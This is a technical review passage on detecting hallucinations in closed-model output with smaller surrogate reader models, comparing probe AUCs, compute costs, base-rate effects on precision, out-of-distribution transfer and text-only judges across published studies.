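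A more direct test would change what the reader knows. Researchers could train one of two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on articles that cover half of the facts in the test answers, then confirm that it can answer questions about those facts. They would then train a new probe in each copy with the same labelled examples. If missing knowledge causes the false alarms, they should become less common in the covered half and stay about the same in the other. Differences in model size or design couldn't explain this result, because both are the same in the two copies.

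### Where a larger reader has helped

A larger reader normally stores more facts, so it should help most when it has no source to consult. The table shows the change in AUC from the smaller reader to the larger in the main comparisons.

| Test | Does the reader get a source? | Readers compared | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues, long answers by Llama 3.1 8B | No | 8B and 70B | +0.023 |
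| Han and colleagues, claims by GPT-4o-mini | No | 3B and 405B | +0.083 |
| Han and colleagues, claims by three older closed systems | No | 8B and 70B | −0.048 to −0.023 |
| Yeh and colleagues, surprise alone | No | Two sizes in each of six families | At most 0.007 either way |
| Singh and colleagues, RAGTruth answers | Yes | Two sizes in each of three families | −0.005 to +0.023 |
| Singh and colleagues, ANLI sentence pairs | Yes | Two sizes in each of three families | +0.016 to +0.052 |

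A larger reader helps most clearly when trained probes are used without a source, while the RAGTruth results barely change with size. One would expect this, because when the source is in the prompt, a small model only has to notice that the text differs from it, and storing more facts may not help much. The results for CH-Wang and colleagues' three sizes of Llama 2, which all had the source, also fit this pattern.

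The other rows show that a larger reader doesn't always help. When surprise is the only signal, a larger reader adds almost nothing even without a source, perhaps because the score mostly reflects phrasing. The larger Llama did worse than the smaller one on claims by the older closed systems, possibly because its probe overfit. Even if a reader stores a fact, its probe may not be able to use it.

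The ANLI results also fit the pattern poorly. ANLI, too, supplies the text to check against, so stored facts should matter little. Yet going from the smaller Qwen to the larger raised the AUC from 0.886 to 0.938, five times the gain on RAGTruth. Singh and colleagues attribute a rise in AUC from 0.952 to 0.990 on their medical test to the biomedical knowledge of larger models, but the two scores come from different families, Pythia and Qwen, which weakens the evidence for that explanation. Within each family the gain was between 0.006 and 0.020, smaller than on ANLI, though the medical scores were already close to the maximum.

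A larger reader may help when the small one lacks something the task requires, either a fact or the ability to follow a difficult inference. Many RAGTruth errors are plain mismatches with the source, so a small reader may be good enough to detect them. Gupta and Buscaldi's 1.7-billion-parameter reader did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter writer, but this doesn't settle the matter because it isn't clear whether the small reader had the source passages.

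Every comparison also changes something besides size. In Obeso and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers to Llama 3.1 8B's 32, and its hidden states are twice as long, so the same LoRA settings give it about five times as many trainable adapter weights. It is also a later release, with different training after the initial phase. The readers in the grid belong to four model families and may have been trained on different numbers of labelled answers. Han and colleagues' probes had different amounts of training data, and Singh and colleagues' classifiers receive many more input features from some models than from others.

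The missing experiment would run several sizes of one model family on the same answers, once with the source documents and once without. Every probe would train on the same labels and have the same number of trainable weights. Researchers could match the number of weights in linear probes by compressing all readers' hidden states to the same length. If size mainly adds knowledge, the largest reader's advantage should shrink when the documents are present, especially for facts that the small reader hasn't learned. If the advantage stays the same, it comes from something else, such as better reasoning or more informative hidden states.

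### The cost of a larger reader, and of documents

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter reader needs

2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 16 trillion operations

and a 70-billion-parameter reader needs 140 trillion, almost nine times as many. The question adds a little to both. A linear probe adds almost nothing, since it performs only a few thousand multiplications per token. Memory may matter more in practice. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 16 gigabytes for the small reader and 140 for the large one, which usually means several graphics processors instead of one.

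The alternative is to give the small reader documents. With 3,000 tokens of retrieved text and the same answer, it processes 4,000 tokens and needs 64 trillion operations, less than half as many as the large reader without documents. A method that compares passes with and without the documents would need 80 trillion. The small reader can take in about 7,750 tokens of documents before it costs as much as the large reader does without any. (These figures leave out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, which adds relatively little at such lengths.)

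If every claim needs its own search, the small reader can need more computation than the large one. In Han and colleagues' experiments, biographies of about 500 tokens contained roughly 50 to 70 claims, so a 1,000-token answer might contain 100. If the small reader processes a separate 500-token passage for each claim, it reads at least 50,000 tokens and needs 800 trillion operations, nearly six times as many as the large reader. At the price Han and colleagues paid for web checking, searching for and labeling 100 claims would cost about 66 cents, and the user would have to wait for the results.

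A larger reader helps only with facts that appeared in its training data, while documents can also supply facts that no reader has learned, including recent ones. But search doesn't remove all the false alarms on obscure facts. If it finds no page about the footballer, his correct year of birth remains unsupported. Even with web search, Claude, a much stronger model than an 8-billion-parameter reader, mislabelled true details. When documents are available, a small text classifier such as MiniCheck is also a strong alternative to a reader. MiniCheck beat all seven of Singh and colleagues' readers on unfamiliar data. None of these experiments compares a small reader with documents to a large one without them on the same answers.

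It may make sense to use the small reader first and search only for the details it flags. In the example with 80 true and 20 fabricated details, the reader that recognises 70 of the true ones would send 30 details to the search instead of 100, including all 20 fabrications. The search could then clear most of the 10 true ones. A detector that matches the best long-form probes, set to wrongly flag 10% of true details, would send about 22 details to the search, 14 fabricated and 8 true. The other 6 fabrications would go unchecked, and if Cheang and colleagues are right, many of them would be errors about well-known subjects.

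## What changes when the writer is a present closed model

Most of the closed models in the surrogate experiments are now several generations old. They include GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PerplexityAI and GPT-4o-mini, the newest of which came out in July 2024. *InterpDetect* (2025) uses a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters to read answers by GPT-4.1 mini, which came out in April 2025 and seems to be the most recent closed writer in a published test. Nobody seems to have published such a test on text by a closed model from 2026.

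The GPT-4.1 mini answers draw on retrieved documents, which the reader also gets. The method computes an external context score and a parametric knowledge score, like those in ReDeEP, and trains a classifier on them. Its F1 was higher than that of every other system in the comparison except GPT-5 and RAGAS, a framework for checking answers against their sources. All the language models in the comparison had higher precision than recall on these answers, so they missed hallucinations more often than they raised false alarms. *InterpDetect* suggests that GPT-4.1 mini writes so fluently that its subtle errors are easy to miss.

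This is a good result for such a small reader, but the evidence is in the prompt, so it doesn't test what happens when the writer has more knowledge than the reader. Singh and colleagues claim that their readers work just as well on text from a closed model such as GPT-4, but they couldn't check this without writer labels.

### Context the reader doesn't get

A present closed model often has much more in its context than the user's question. The system prompt may contain a shop's returns policy, for example. The model may also search the web, query a database or work through a long calculation before it answers, and the company may hide that reasoning or return only a summary of it. An open-weight model given only the question and the final answer lacks all of this information.

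Suppose an employee asks how many pumps are in the Leeds warehouse. The closed model queries the inventory system, which returns 412, and answers, "There are 412 pumps in Leeds." Another time, it miscopies the number and writes 142.

| Tool output | Number in the answer | Reader with the tool output | Reader without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 412 | The numbers match | Nothing to compare |
| 412 | 142 | The numbers differ | Nothing to compare |

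No reader model, however large, can tell the two answers apart without the tool output. A probe trained on answers given from memory may well flag both, because a model without access to the inventory could only have invented such a number. Flagging the correct answer would be a false alarm, and retraining the probe to accept it would make the probe accept the wrong answer too.

Benchmarks for tool use avoid the problem by giving the judge the missing material. In *ToolHACE* (2026), the judge receives the whole dialogue, including the system prompt and tool responses, and an answer counts as clean only if it is fully grounded in the tool output. One error it describes is an answer of "Miami" when the tool returned "Gonzaga".

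How much of the context a user can recover depends on who runs the system. A developer who wrote the system prompt and operates the database can put both in the reader's prompt, while someone checking a colleague's pasted chat has neither. Neither person can get reasoning or search results that stay on the company's servers. Han and colleagues' readers had their lowest scores on PerplexityAI, which searches the web. Missing pages may partly explain this, since a true statement from a page the reader never received can look unsupported.

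Supplying the context may require a different probe. A probe trained only on questions and answers wasn't trained on hidden states that follow several thousand words of tool output, and it hasn't learned to compare an answer with a source.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tests how detectors perform on data outside their training distribution. All its experiments use self-reading, and the main results are for Llama 2 7B.

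They first checked how much of the detectors' success on RAGTruth could come from recognising the task. They compared the detectors with a rule that flagged every business description and passed everything else, without using the content of the answers. On Llama 2 7B's answers, this rule had an AUC of 0.712, close to ReDeEP's 0.733 and slightly above SAPLMA's 0.704. On GPT-4's answers, it reached 0.776. A linear probe could identify the business descriptions perfectly from the model's hidden states, so any detector with access to those states could use the same shortcut.

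The transfer test applied detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages. Llama 2 7B also answered these questions, and Llama 3 70B labelled its answers by comparing them with reference answers. The table gives the AUC.

| Detector | Trained and tested on RAGTruth | Trained and tested on SQuAD | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
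| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.699 | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| Classifier on sparse autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.485 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | – | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 | 0.516 |

The scores in the last column are close to chance, but the middle column is a better baseline for them than the first. A linear probe trained on SQuAD reached only 0.686, so changing the training data lowered its score by about 0.17, not by the 0.28 gap between the first and last columns. ReDeEP scored no better on SQuAD even after being tuned on it, so poor transfer doesn't explain its low score there.

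The published AUCs for the first three detectors also seem to come from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. On RAGTruth, the sparse autoencoder classifier's precision and recall imply that it correctly classified 85.4% of the hallucinated answers and 56.7% of the sound ones. Its reported AUC is exactly the average of these two figures. Calculated this way, a detector that flags everything gets 0.5, even if it gives hallucinated answers higher scores than sound ones. In the reverse test, the same classifier, trained on SQuAD, flagged every RAGTruth answer. Some of the drop may therefore come from a threshold that no longer suits the data. The threshold can't explain the whole drop, because SAPLMA's AUC apparently does use scores and still fell to 0.552.

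By contrast, the self-reading probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers did as well on new medical questions as on familiar kinds. Their training data covered far more topics, and the probes score single details instead of whole answers. The test was also easier, because the same models wrote the answers and the same annotator labelled them as in training. A detector may therefore work about as well on new topics but still be useless on a new task that defines hallucination differently.

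When a surrogate is used on text from a current closed model instead of old open ones, the style and the kinds of error change, and the task probably does too. Neither study tests that change.

### Sixteen detectors under one protocol

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets that range from trivia to code and tool use. The main tests use answers written by four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and none by closed models. All the hidden-state detectors use self-reading. GPT-4o-mini labelled whole answers as correct or hallucinated.

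The table shows AUC averaged over all the datasets for two of the models. The best detector in each group is the one with the highest average.

| Signal | Llama 3.2 3B, group average | Llama 3.2 3B, best detector | Qwen3 8B, group average | Qwen3 8B, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.661 | 0.693 | 0.606 | 0.625 |
| Token probabilities | 0.665 | 0.684 | 0.646 | 0.718 |
| Hidden states | 0.659 | 0.755 | 0.650 | 0.757 |

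The best hidden-state detectors are clearly ahead, but the average one isn't. Results also vary widely by task. With Qwen3 8B, SAPLMA had an AUC of 0.898 on tool use, 0.809 on question answering and 0.601 on code.

The group averages may overstate how well the weaker detectors perform. Li and colleagues list more than 500 AUCs by task, and none is below 0.50, although many are barely above it. Detectors that do little better than guessing should sometimes fall below 0.50 by chance, so the researchers may have reversed the scores when they did. That would raise the averages of weak detectors and make the groups look more alike.

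The comparison also favours the best hidden-state detectors, because they trained on labelled answers from each dataset while the text and probability methods didn't. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), on financial question answering, uses a fairer design, also with self-reading. It trains a classifier on output signals, using the same labels as the hidden-state probe. One of these signals comes from showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is correct. The paper picks the best of three versions of this classifier, which gives the output signals a small advantage.

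OpenHalDet therefore broadens the evidence on self-reading, but it doesn't test transfer, because it fits and tests every detector within the same dataset. Its text-only group covers only the writer's stated confidence and comparisons between several sampled answers, so it leaves out classifiers fine-tuned to check text and web search.

### Fewer errors, less reliable flags

Even a detector that transferred perfectly would have lower precision on a more accurate writer, because there are fewer fabrications to catch. The table shows the drop for 1,000 details, using the 72% recall at a 10% false positive rate that Obeso and colleagues report for their best LoRA probe on LongFact. That result comes from Llama 3.3 70B reading its own text, so a surrogate may do worse.

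| Fabricated details | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (30%) | 216 | 70 | 76% |
| 100 (10%) | 72 | 90 | 44% |
| 50 (5%) | 36 | 95 | 27% |
| 20 (2%) | 14 | 98 | 13% |

A report might contain 60 names, dates and figures. If 10% are fabricated, the detector catches four of the six errors and also flags five correct details. If 2% are fabricated, the report has about one error, which the detector will probably catch, but it will also flag six correct details. Most readers would soon ignore the flags.

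These rates are plausible. Only about one in twenty of GPT-4's answers to RAGTruth's questions contained a hallucination, and the share of details that were false would be even lower.

The owner can raise the threshold, but then the detector misses more fabrications. Suppose the scores of true and fabricated details follow two bell curves of the same width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.905. At 10% false positives, these curves give a recall of 72%, which matches the published result. If 2% of the details are fabricated and the owner wants half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate has to fall to about 0.5%, where the detector catches about 23% of the fabrications. Real scores may not follow these curves at such high thresholds, and Obeso and colleagues don't report recall at such low false positive rates.

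Finding the right threshold requires labelled text from the writer. If 2% of the details are fabricated, checking 1,000 turns up only about 20 fabrications, so an estimated recall of 72% would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. Automatic labels are risky when fabrications are this rare. At its measured false positive rate of 15.8%, Obeso and colleagues' annotator would wrongly label about 155 of the 980 true details as fabricated, nearly eight times the number of real fabrications. People would have to recheck every detail it rejected before using the labels to set a threshold.

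### Detectors that need only the text

Text-only methods are an alternative to surrogates when the writer is a closed model. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, names portability as the main advantage of these methods and describes hidden-state detectors as often tied to a particular architecture, layer or checkpoint. A surrogate probe is tied to its reader in the same way, but like text-only methods, it can process text from any writer.

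When documents are available, the small text classifier MiniCheck has beaten a set of surrogate readers on unfamiliar data. Without documents, the obvious competitor is a language model that judges the answer. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) prompts a "blind judge", which gets only the question and the answer, to look for contradictions of well-known facts, inconsistencies within the answer and suspiciously specific details. A surrogate probe may have learned to use that last cue too.

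When Obeso and colleagues asked the Llama models about sentences in their own long answers, the AUC was at most 0.68, which seems to be evidence against using models as judges. The researchers tried many prompts and used only sentences whose marked details were all supported or all fabricated, so careless prompting and mixed sentences don't explain the low scores. Llama 3.3 70B did substantially better than Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that a stronger judge might do better still, but the researchers didn't test an outside judge.

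Elsewhere, stronger judges have usually beaten small readers on the same data. GPT-4.1 did so in Vazhentsev and colleagues' test, and GPT-5 did so on answers written by GPT-4.1 mini.

A third comparison is closer. In *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, Wilson and Akrout run finished text through an open embedding model, which turns each token into a vector. They fit two prediction rules on labelled text, one for sound passages and one for hallucinated ones. Each rule predicts a token's vector from the previous token's. The score for a new passage is

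Δ = E_h − E_c

where E_h is the total prediction error of the rule for hallucinated text and E_c that of the rule for sound text. A negative score means the hallucinated rule predicts the passage better. This is a form of surrogate reading, because the embedding model doesn't need to be the writer.

The next table gives their results on FELM, a set of 4,427 labelled sentences, 18% of which are false. We added the scores of a detector that flags every sentence.

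| Detector | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.483 | 0.671 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.255 | 0.559 |
| Qwen3 embedding model, 0.6B | 0.448 | 0.677 |
| Mistral, 7.2B | 0.447 | 0.670 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.430 | 0.684 |
| Flagging everything | 0.30 | 0.50 |

GPT-4 is ahead on F1, and Llama 3 is ahead on balanced accuracy by only 0.013. The readers' scores are somewhat optimistic, because Wilson and Akrout report each one at the threshold that maximises it. They also tested on only 100 answers. A judge from March 2023, with no training on labelled examples, was therefore about as good as these readers, and judges have improved a great deal since.

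Their results on other data do little to change this. On GPT-3's biographies, their best reader had an average precision of 0.853 for sentences with errors, against 0.820 for one version of SelfCheckGPT. The best version in Manakul and colleagues' own tests reached 0.934, but on all 238 passages rather than the 32 used here. On summaries from the HaluEval benchmark, Llama 3 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.993. But ChatGPT wrote the false summaries on request, while the correct ones are the originals, so the detector may have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style.

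A model with web search can look up facts that neither a reader nor a blind judge has learned. The data from Obeso and colleagues can't show how much this helps, because a model with web search produced the labels and would score almost perfectly by definition. Searching also takes a lot of work. Obeso and colleagues note that a single sentence may yield tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and model calls.

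The published evidence therefore doesn't show that hidden states are worth using when a strong judge is available and affordable. The best surrogate result without documents came from a LoRA probe in a 70-billion-parameter reader, and no one has compared that probe with a strong outside judge on the same text.

### Choosing what to check

A surrogate can still help decide which details to check first when fabrications are rare. In the last row of the base-rate table, the 112 flagged details include 14 of the 20 fabrications, while 112 details chosen at random would include about two. A flagged detail is therefore more than six times as likely to be false as the average detail.

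Using the surrogate first saves more when a person checks the claims than when software does. Han and colleagues paid $6.60 per 1,000 claims for automatic web checking, and at that price the surrogate would save less than $6. A person who spends five minutes on each claim would need 83 hours to check all 1,000, but only about nine to check the 112 flagged ones. A surrogate also suits confidential text, since the owner can run it locally without sending the answer to another company.

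For this purpose, the owner can send the details to the checker in order of score, highest first, until the time or money runs out. This avoids resetting a threshold for every new writer, but it works only if the ranking is reliable on that writer's text. To test that, the checker should also look at a random sample of the low-scoring details. If errors are about as common there as at the top of the list, the surrogate isn't helping.
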